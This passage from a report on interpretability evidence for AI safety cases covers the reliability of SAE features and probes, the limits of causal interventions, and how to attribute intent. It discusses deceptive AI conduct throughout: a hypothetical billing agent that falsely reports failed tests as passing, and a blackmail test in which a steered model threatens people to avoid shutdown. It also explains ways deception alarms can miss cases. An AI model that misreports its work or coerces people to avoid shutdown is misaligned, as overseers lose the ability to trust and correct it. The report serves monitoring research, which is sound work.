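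The two SAEs shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B and 42% on Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. One label described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and scored 0.865 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity, compared with an average of 0.72. But the feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and a label about characters inside longer words. A good label therefore doesn't show that a second training run would find the same feature.

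Three studies from 2026 give a wider range of results. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Lim, Dasari and colleagues, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three seeds at each of several settings. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* compared seeds on Gemma 3 and Llama models, some of which had part of their weights pruned. All three studies used TopK SAEs and a similarity threshold of 0.7.

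| Study | Model | What counted as recurring | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Shared with one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Shared with one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Present in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 64 | Pythia 70M | Present in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 256 | Pythia 70M | Present in both other runs | 3% |
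| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and Llama | Unique match in one other run | 1.1–3.9% |

Differences in matching rules probably don't explain most of the spread. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they switched to one-to-one matching. The SAE's settings matter more. In the Pythia 70M experiments, allowing 256 active features per token instead of 64 removed nearly all the stability. On GPT-2, SAEs with the classic penalty were far more stable, with 81% of features recurring in almost every run, but they rebuilt the activations less accurately. With longer training, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

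The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly unimportant. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions. Stable features more often had labels about phrases, grammar or broader meanings, which is mildly encouraging for a feature such as "deception". However, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. The alarm in Grosse's 2024 sketch relies on features of high concern that are almost never active in normal use, so those might be particularly likely to change between runs.

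An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, as in their artificial example, but the SAEs divided that region differently. For a safety case, a developer might do better to monitor the whole region than to trust one direction within it.

Few developers will train 96 SAEs to check one feature. Lim and colleagues looked for a method that takes less compute and found that six statistics from a single run predicted whether a feature would recur in other runs, with an AUROC of 0.869. They left out features that recurred in only one of the two other runs. The best single predictor was a feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours, and the researchers were surprised that crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. The predictor also worked on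 larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. None of the models had more than 410 million parameters, so a developer would have to test the method again on a frontier model.

### Larger dictionaries

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested whether SAEs on GPT-2 were complete by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then rebuilt activations better, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE had lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

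To test whether features were atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke the "Albert Einstein" feature down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components explained only about 55% of the variation in the original directions. The second SAE is also trained to favour sparse combinations, so its components may not be atomic either.

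Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical features exist. For the billing agent, a small SAE might have one feature for deception, while a larger one has separate features for bluffing in games, lying to customers and faking test results. "The deception feature" then refers to a feature of one particular SAE, and a developer who changes the SAE has to check the label again.

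### After the model changes

A developer may keep using the same detector while continuing to train the model. Duan (2026) tested whether detectors still work after model updates in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using linear probes on two small open models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways, left the probes unchanged and tested them again.

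Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a drop this large 57% of the time, compared with 8% for probes for refusal.

Duan recovered most of the lost performance by training new probes on the updated models. The information was still there, but its direction had changed. In a separate test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes without new labels. Duan recommends rechecking every probe after fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes were more robust to updates when they used each activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples.

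SAE features may change less. According to *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics problems mainly affected a small subset of its features. This helps a developer only if the feature used in the safety case is outside that subset.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

An automatic label's score measures how well a language model can predict from it where the feature is active. 

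*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in this way on networks that had learned nothing. The researchers took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and either replaced the weights with random numbers or used the weights from before training began. They trained SAEs on these networks and labelled the features in the usual way. The scores for random and trained networks overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on smaller ones. As a control, the researchers replaced the usual vector for each token in a trained model with a new random one each time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a meaningless feature.

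For one feature in an untrained network, the labelling model wrote that the word "papers" often refers to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. But the passage that activated the feature most was about abrasive papers used for sanding. The feature responded only to the token "papers", and the labelling model added the meaning. An untrained network can have such a feature because a token enters it as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find.

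Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at any depth. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. But the standard score missed the difference, so a feature labelled "deception" could score well because it responds to "lie", "fake" and "pretend". A developer can check for this by testing the feature on deceptive messages without such words and on honest messages that contain them.

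Training with several seeds can reveal problems that a label's score does not show. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but labels could still score highly.

Researchers can make part of the autoencoder random too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an SAE's weights at their random starting values, or kept its feature directions close to where they started. The labels of these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The two kinds did about equally well at detecting concepts and at editing what the model says. Good results on these standard tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

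In the same paper, the researchers trained four types of SAE on artificial activations they had generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones, whereas a developer looking for signs of a rare, dangerous plan is interested in the rare ones.

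### When a feature is silent for no apparent reason

A feature often splits into several in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. This does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and use them together.

They also found a more troublesome kind of split. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", though the model could still spell that word. A separate feature for "short" had taken over the information about its first letter. When the researchers ablated that feature, the model became much less likely to answer "S". When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, ablating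 the rest had no significant effect.

They call this absorption, and it follows from the training objective. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can combine the two in one feature and activate one feature instead of two, as with the blue square. The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short". In a small artificial example, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

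A feature with this problem can look like a good one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes how a "starts with S" feature might activate on 95% of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. This could be serious if a "deception" feature is used as an alarm. If a coding agent often claims to have run tests that it skipped, the SAE might learn a feature for that particular lie and combine it with the general direction for deception. The "deception" feature would then fail to activate on one of the agent's common lies. Researchers who labeled the feature from the passages that activate it most might never notice, because those passages would not include the missed lies.

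A developer can look for such gaps by training a linear probe for the same concept and reading the cases where the probe gives a high score but the feature does not activate. Chanin and colleagues found their example this way, but they could be sure of their labels because anyone can check the first letter of a word.

### Two features for "green"

All the labels so far describe when a feature is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that such a label can't specify what would change in the model's computation if someone suppressed the feature. Two features with the same label might affect the computation differently.

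In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), researchers asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features seemed to represent green. They were active on the same token in the question, sat in similar middle layers, and directly promoted output words related to green. The passages that activated them most were also similar. Suppressing Feature A changed nothing, but suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

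The difference appeared in the later features that each one influenced. The researchers estimated this influence with a measure called TWERA, which gives more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. Feature A mainly influenced features for writing hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours in web design. Feature B influenced features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green".

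If Feature A is about green in hexadecimal, suppressing it should change the model's answer to a question about the code for green. The researchers tested this by asking for that code, and suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This supports the revised label more strongly than another set of matching passages would, because the experiment could have disproved a prediction based on the label.

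They found a similar case with the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three active features all appeared to be about blue, but their connections suggested that one was about colour in general and another about red, green and blue as a set. The third was about naming the colour blue, and only suppressing that one changed the answer.

To see whether the method works more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features affected the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be the right one, and varied the information it received. They scored each ranking as

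normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

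The standard information was barely better than guessing. In a group of five, the right feature would rank third on average by guessing, about 2.8 with the passages alone, and about 2.4 with all three kinds of information. The researchers had chosen features that look alike, so ordinary labels probably do better in most cases. But an auditor who searches a million features for "deception" will also find several that look alike and have to choose among them.

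Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments, shared at a lab meeting. The comparison does avoid one form of circularity, because experiments on the model, rather than anyone's reading of the labels, determined the right answer in each group.

Anthropic also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an extramarital affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation that activated on similar passages and had similar output words. Only one had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others fed into features about discussing it. The model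 resorted to blackmail when they steered it with that one feature, but not when they steered it with any of the others.

It is only one scenario, and adding a feature artificially doesn't show that the model relies on it without that intervention. Still, Grosse's alarm needs the same kind of distinction, between a feature for writing about Voldemort's plans and one that leads the model to carry out a harmful plan of its own. If researchers could reliably distinguish the two by their downstream connections, the alarm could respond only to the second. Nobody has shown that this works for features of that kind.

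### What a safety case should record about a label

A label such as "deception" is a conclusion, and a reader can't tell from the label alone how much evidence supports it. One proposal is to give each label an evidence profile, which lists the evidence for the label and limits the claim to what that evidence supports. The profile would cover how reliably the feature separates the cases it should, how the model's behaviour changes when researchers alter the feature, and whether another label would fit equally well.

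Developers are most likely to neglect testing rival labels, because good results on the other two tests can seem sufficient. Suppose a feature called "concealing failures" separates the billing agent's false reports from its true ones, and the agent reports honestly once researchers ablate it. Researchers then find that the feature is also active when the agent leaves trivial details out of a summary. The earlier results still hold, but "leaving something out" is now the better label, and an alarm based on the feature will often go off during harmless work.

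A safety case that names a feature could include a record like the one below. The entries are invented and describe a feature that the billing company calls "deception".

| What to record | Example entry | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact instrument | Model version 3, layer 20, SAE with 65,000 features, seed 7, feature 4,112 | Someone has changed the model or the SAE |
| Source and score of the label | Written by a language model from 50 passages; scores 0.88, and labels from an untrained copy of the model average 0.85 | The label fits only certain words |
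| Rival labels | Doubt and role-play ruled out; omission not tested | The feature represents something broader or different |
| Missed cases | Silent on 12% of known false reports, mostly about skipped tests | Another feature has absorbed part of the concept |
| Recurrence | Present in nine of ten retrained SAEs, and in two of three dictionary sizes | The feature depends on one training run |
| Effects | Feeds into features for writing status reports; ablation results attached | A lookalike feature drives the behaviour |
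| Last check | Repeated after the latest fine-tuning | The direction has moved |
| Strongest supported claim | Flags many false test reports in coding sessions | The case claims more than the evidence supports |

The same record would also work for descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, which can contain false details. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer could attach a defeater to the claim wherever an entry is missing or weak. In this example, the developer hasn't ruled out omission and knows that the feature misses one kind of lie. Until that changes, the safety case could call the feature "feature 4,112" so that reviewers don't take the word "deception" as evidence.

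## Intervention experiments on what a feature does

A neutral name such as "feature 4,112" stops reviewers from assuming too much, but the engineer at the billing company still needs to know whether the feature contributed to the false report. Observing when the feature is active can't show this, so researchers test for a causal link by changing the activations.

### Removing, replacing and adding

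In an ablation or steering experiment, researchers run the model twice on the same input, once normally and once with the feature's direction removed or added at a chosen layer. In the second run, the later layers compute from the altered activations. The researchers then compare the two outputs.

Patching takes the new value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and insert the stored activation in the same place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location. Researchers can also patch a single direction *v* of length one. If *a* is the Eiffel Tower activation and *b* the Colosseum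 activation, the patched activation is

*b* + (*v* · *a* − *v* · *b*)*v*.

If *a* extends 3 units along *v* and *b* extends −1, the patch adds 4*v* and leaves everything else in *b* unchanged.

These experiments can show that a direction is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it contributes. Suppose the billing agent misreports the tests in 80 of 100 reruns of a session. If ablating the direction reduces this to 0, the direction was necessary for misreporting in that session. If ablation only reduces it to 50, the direction contributed, but the agent can misreport without it. To test sufficiency, the engineer patches the direction from a dishonest session into sessions in which the agent reports honestly. If false reports rise from 2 to 95 in 100, the direction is close to sufficient, given everything else in those sessions.

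A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary if the model can produce that behaviour another way. The reverse can also be true if the behaviour requires something else as well, such as information that the tests failed.

Ablation can produce both false positives and false negatives. Removing almost any important component may damage the model, so the false report might disappear because the agent can no longer write a coherent report. False negatives can come from backup components, which Makelov and colleagues mention as a known problem. These are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate another component. So if the agent writes the same false report after the ablation, the ablated direction may still have produced the original.

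### What each kind of evidence supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

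| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations produce refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
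| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same holds for other prompts |

Accurate probes and automatic labels that predict when a feature is active belong on the first rung. Most ablation, patching and steering experiments belong on the second. A claim about a particular incident, such as that the agent would have told the truth in this session without feature 4,112, belongs on the third.

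Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. An engineer can compare what a model does with and without an edit by rerunning it on the same input with the same random choices, but this shows only the effect of that particular edit. To conclude that the agent would have told the truth if it had not wanted to mislead anyone, the engineer also has to show that the edit removed that aim and changed nothing else. Joshi and colleagues likewise require a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed.

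A direction that reliably changes behaviour has been called a "control handle", and for some uses that is enough. For example, a developer who suppresses evaluation awareness during a test mainly needs the model to behave as it would outside the test. The claim that the model represents honesty along a direction is stronger, because a direction that changes behaviour might still mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model doesn't normally use.

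Researchers' wording often obscures the difference. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They based this judgment partly on verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Readable from the start, but rarely useful for steering

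Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether the direction found by an accurate probe can also be used to control the model, as people may be tempted to assume. The experiments used six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints saved during training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Xun tested each of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, or cells, on four families of simple tasks.

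In every cell, Xun trained a linear probe to read the variable that determined the right answer. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onward at every model size. The models' outputs took far longer to reflect the variable. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output was 0.524 at first, barely better than guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last step.

Xun then added a vector of length one in the probe's direction to the activation and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to the best alternative. To estimate how much change any edit of that size would cause, Xun also added random vectors of the same length in the same place. In 43 of the 48 cells, the effect of the probe's direction was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. In four cells, all in the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer.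 It helped in only one cell, the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

About two of 48 cells would fall outside that band by chance, so five is not many more than expected, though chance is a less convincing explanation for four harmful results so close together. The size of the edit may also matter. At step 1,000, activations in the largest model typically extended only 0.038 along the probe's direction, so an edit of length one was about 26 times that. By the end of training they typically extended 2.16, so the same edit was less than half of that. Xun also tried other strengths and found no effect at any of them in the cells where the standard edit had none.

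Xun concludes that the results support using probes to read a model's internal state, but not to change its behaviour. Xun argues that a safety case relying on probe accuracy alone claims causal influence when it has only measured whether information can be read from the model. The warning is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that steering generally fails. Steering worked with the "desperation" feature in Anthropic's blackmail test. Xun tested only one kind of edit, at one place in the model, along directions chosen for reading. The tasks were narrow contrasts in answer format, which a probe may be able to recognise from the prompt's wording long before the model learns to use them. A replication on two models from another family, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

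### Four tests that attention heads did not all pass

A component can pass several causal tests and still not do what researchers think it does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of simple problem, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working out times.

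One of the most promising cases was clock arithmetic in a Qwen model. Quirke switched off five selected attention heads, which cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its former value. On other types of problem, it fell to about 61% at worst, so the damage was fairly specific to clock arithmetic. A simple classifier could also identify the type of problem from the heads' activity. In a third test, Quirke switched off the leading head and then restored its original activity on the prompt tokens, which undid 82% of the damage.

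Quirke's patching experiments showed that the head carried general information about the source prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. If the head controlled whether the model adds or subtracts hours, moving its activity from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add. This patch did raise the probability of the addition prompt's answer, by a factor of about 3.4. But patching between prompts that asked for the same operation raised the probability of the source prompt's answer by a similar factor, about 3.8. Even impossible answers became more likely.

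Seven other heads or groups of heads also passed the first three tests in the main comparison, but none passed the transfer test. For some, the effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction, and for others a control produced as much change. In a Llama model, for example, restoring one head repaired 95% of the damage on comparison problems, but moving its activity to a prompt that asked for the opposite comparison made the source answer less likely.

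Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. Adding a direction known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't say which task to do. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small transformer trained for this check, one of three training runs produced a compact state that could override the prompt. Adding that state raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The heads in the main experiment had to override an explicit instruction, so they may have failed because the method isn't sensitive enough in that setting. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

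The result is relevant to Grosse's 2024 sketch, in which the alarm features are active when a model organism misbehaves and switching them off stops the misbehaviour. Those findings correspond to Quirke's tests of readability and necessity, but they would not show that a feature carries "intent to carry out a harmful plan" into a case with a different plan.

### Effects that the intervention creates

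A patch can also change behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a tiny network. For an input *x*, it computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then the output

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*.

The third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

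The direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 points equally along the first two numbers. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output now matches that for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change the third number, which normally carries the input. Instead, the patch used the difference in the first number to make the second nonzero, activating what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. The hidden state (3, 2, 1) also lies outside the network's normal range, because the second number is normally 0 for every input.

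They found something similar in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the model correctly predicts "Mary", relying partly on the order in which the two names first appear. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. They looked for name order in an MLP layer, a part of the network that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found no significant role for that layer in the task. Patching the learned direction from a sentence with the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

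They also found a direction that passed this check, in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. Its effect was 140.7% before they removed the ignored part and 127.5% afterwards. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the inventors of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as real facts about how networks represent information across many neurons. They also show that the check can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the third number obviously carries the input, but removing the ignored part of its direction leaves only 20% of the effect.

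The same calculation leaves 40% for the misleading direction, so the check favours the wrong direction. If researchers rescale what remains to length one before patching, both directions keep their full effect, because only one line through the hidden state affects the output. The check can't identify the real carrier in this example, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues are less convincing about GPT-2. They point out that the learned direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. But Makelov and colleagues had already explained that several components contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. The whole-layer result is harder to dismiss, because if the model normally got the order of the names from that layer, replacing all of it should have had some effect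 in the expected direction.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A developer who wants to control the model can use a dormant pathway if it works reliably, but that pathway can't help an engineer find out why the agent wrote a false report last Tuesday, because it was inactive at the time.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a learned direction often has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. If researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, patching a direction trained with DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input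 did. The rest of the state must then have contributed roughly −2 times the effect of replacing the input.

Standard DAS training produces such directions because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend always reporting the whole-state effect next to the effect of the learned direction. This comparison would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, but not the misleading direction in the tiny network, where patching all three numbers also changes the output from 1 to 5. The comparison shows whether a place in the model matters, but not which direction there is responsible for the effect.

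### Several causal accounts of the same network

Even if every intervention has the predicted effect, a different account of the network may predict the same effects. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such accounts in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

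The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations. They then started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 placements, covering both algorithms, in which every intervention had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted.

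Larger hidden layers made the problem worse, raising the median number of interpretations found by the first method from 38 with two neurons to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

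DAS uses a linear translation between activations and the steps of an algorithm, which amounts to choosing directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, researchers can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information in the input.

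An intervention experiment can succeed even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task with Mary and John, and trained a flexible translation between their activations and an algorithm that solves it. On test sentences, 100% of the interventions had the effect the algorithm predicted. The translation had in effect learned the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

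Restricting researchers to linear translations therefore prevents the most trivial successes, but it assumes that models store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Several accounts may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a model, but a verdict on intent depends on which account is right. Suppose one account of the billing agent is that it hid the failures, and another is that it copied "all tests pass" from an old log. Both predict a truthful report if the engineer ablates a direction that those words activate. The engineer has to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results, such as deleting the old log and changing nothing else.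 Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling magnetised iron filings from ordinary ones, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

### Controls for a causal claim

No single control deals with all these problems, so the table lists one or two for each, along with the result that should worry a developer.

| Possible problem | Control | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
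| Any edit of that size would change the output | Add random directions of equal length at the same layer and tokens | They have a similar effect |
| The edit pushes activations outside their normal range | Use amounts that occur in ordinary runs, and compare the edited activations with normal ones | The effect appears only with abnormal activations |
| A learned direction uses a dormant pathway | Patch the whole state in the same place | The whole state has little or no effect |
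| Ablation damages the model generally | Test unrelated tasks | They suffer as much |
| A backup hides the feature's role | Ablate the feature and likely backups together | Behaviour changes only when all are gone |
| The patch carries context instead of the named content | Patch between matched cases that share the behaviour or the answer | The output changes just as much |
| The method would fit any network | Repeat it on an untrained copy of the model | The fit is equally good |
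| Another causal account fits | Intervene where the accounts predict different results | The rival's prediction is right |

Random directions are the easiest control to run, but they are a weak one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses, so many real features will have a larger effect. A harder comparison uses other features that are about as active in the same text. An auditor who tests a thousand irrelevant features should also expect about ten of them, by chance, to have a larger effect than all of 99 random directions.

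Suppose adding feature 4,112 to honest sessions raises the billing agent's false reports from 2% to 40%, while no random direction raises them above 6%. The size of the change alone then doesn't explain the effect. The engineer next patches the feature's value from one honest session into another, and false reports rise to 38%. Since neither session contained a false report, the feature can't be carrying a decision to misreport. The patch may bring in details of the other session that confuse the agent.

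If that second patch had left false reports at 2%, and ablation had halved them in dishonest sessions without harming the agent's other work, the company could write, "In billing-repair sessions like those tested, feature 4,112 contributes to false test reports." The words "like those tested" restrict the claim to the second rung, and "contributes" allows for the false reports that remained after ablation.

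## What it takes to say that a model intends something

The company's sentence about feature 4,112 is a claim about cause and effect, but the engineer wanted to know whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. Getting from that claim to an answer is the attribution link, which requires evidence that the plan is the agent's own and some account of what it takes for a language model to have a plan. From here on, we assume that the feature has passed every check on its label, which is now "hiding failed tests".

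### Four states behind one active feature

Even a correct label leaves at least four possibilities open: mention, portrayal, prediction and adoption.

The most innocent reason for a concept to be active is that something mentions it. If the company's guidelines include the words "never hide failed tests", the agent has to represent hiding failed tests in order to follow them. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers told models not to think about a concept, most models still represented it more strongly than usual. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer. A concept can therefore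 be active without being about to affect the output.

In portrayal, the model writes as a character who has the plan. For example, if a prompt calls the agent "Max, the contractor who has never missed a deadline", the agent may write the status line it would expect from Max.

In prediction, the agent attributes the plan to someone else. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer properties of a text's probable author, including their goals, and that its representations of these properties can then shape what it writes. If a former employee filled the project with dishonest notes, the agent may represent that person's habits and continue in the same style. The feature would then help cause a false report even though the plan belonged to the former employee.

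Adoption is what the engineer suspects, that the agent has the plan itself and will act on it. The engineer can look for differences between the four by changing the session:

| State | Change to the session | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Delete the guideline about failed tests | The feature goes silent and the report stays the same |
| Portrayal | Remove the character from the prompt | The false reports stop |
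| Prediction | Replace the former employee's notes with honest ones | The feature goes silent and the reports become honest |
| Adoption | Tell the agent that the engineer will also see a second log | The agent hides the failures there too, or gives up because hiding them no longer works |

The test for adoption is the one Smith and colleagues use to tell strategic deception from a reflex. If the agent writes the same false line regardless of what the engineer can see, the line is probably a learned reflex.

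Portraying a plan is hard to distinguish from adopting one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an early view of language models as role-players that can play many characters. On a newer view, the later stages of training shape one persona, a helpful assistant, and the model by default predicts what that persona would do. The assistant is then also a character, and the model adopts a plan when the assistant has that plan. Internal readings may depend on which persona is active. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes trained on the tasks that Gemma 3 27B chose. The probes also tracked the model's preferences when a system prompt changed them, for instance by giving it a different persona.

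A safety case should count role-play that leads to real actions as adoption, because an agent with access to the company's files does the same damage whether or not it is playing a role. A villain in a story has no such access, so the villain-writing problem in Grosse's sketch is a problem of false alarms. The source of the persona still affects how far the behaviour will spread. A role that comes from one customer's prompt should disappear with that prompt, but training can have wider effects. Beckmann and Butlin cite cases in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, pushed models into a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts.

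Beckmann and Butlin also ask whether a mental state would belong to the model as a whole, to the model as it runs in a single conversation, or to a persona. If the plan to hide failures exists only in one conversation, the company can end it by closing the session, but if it belongs to a persona that the model adopts with every customer, the company has to retrain or withdraw the model.

### What the model would have to represent

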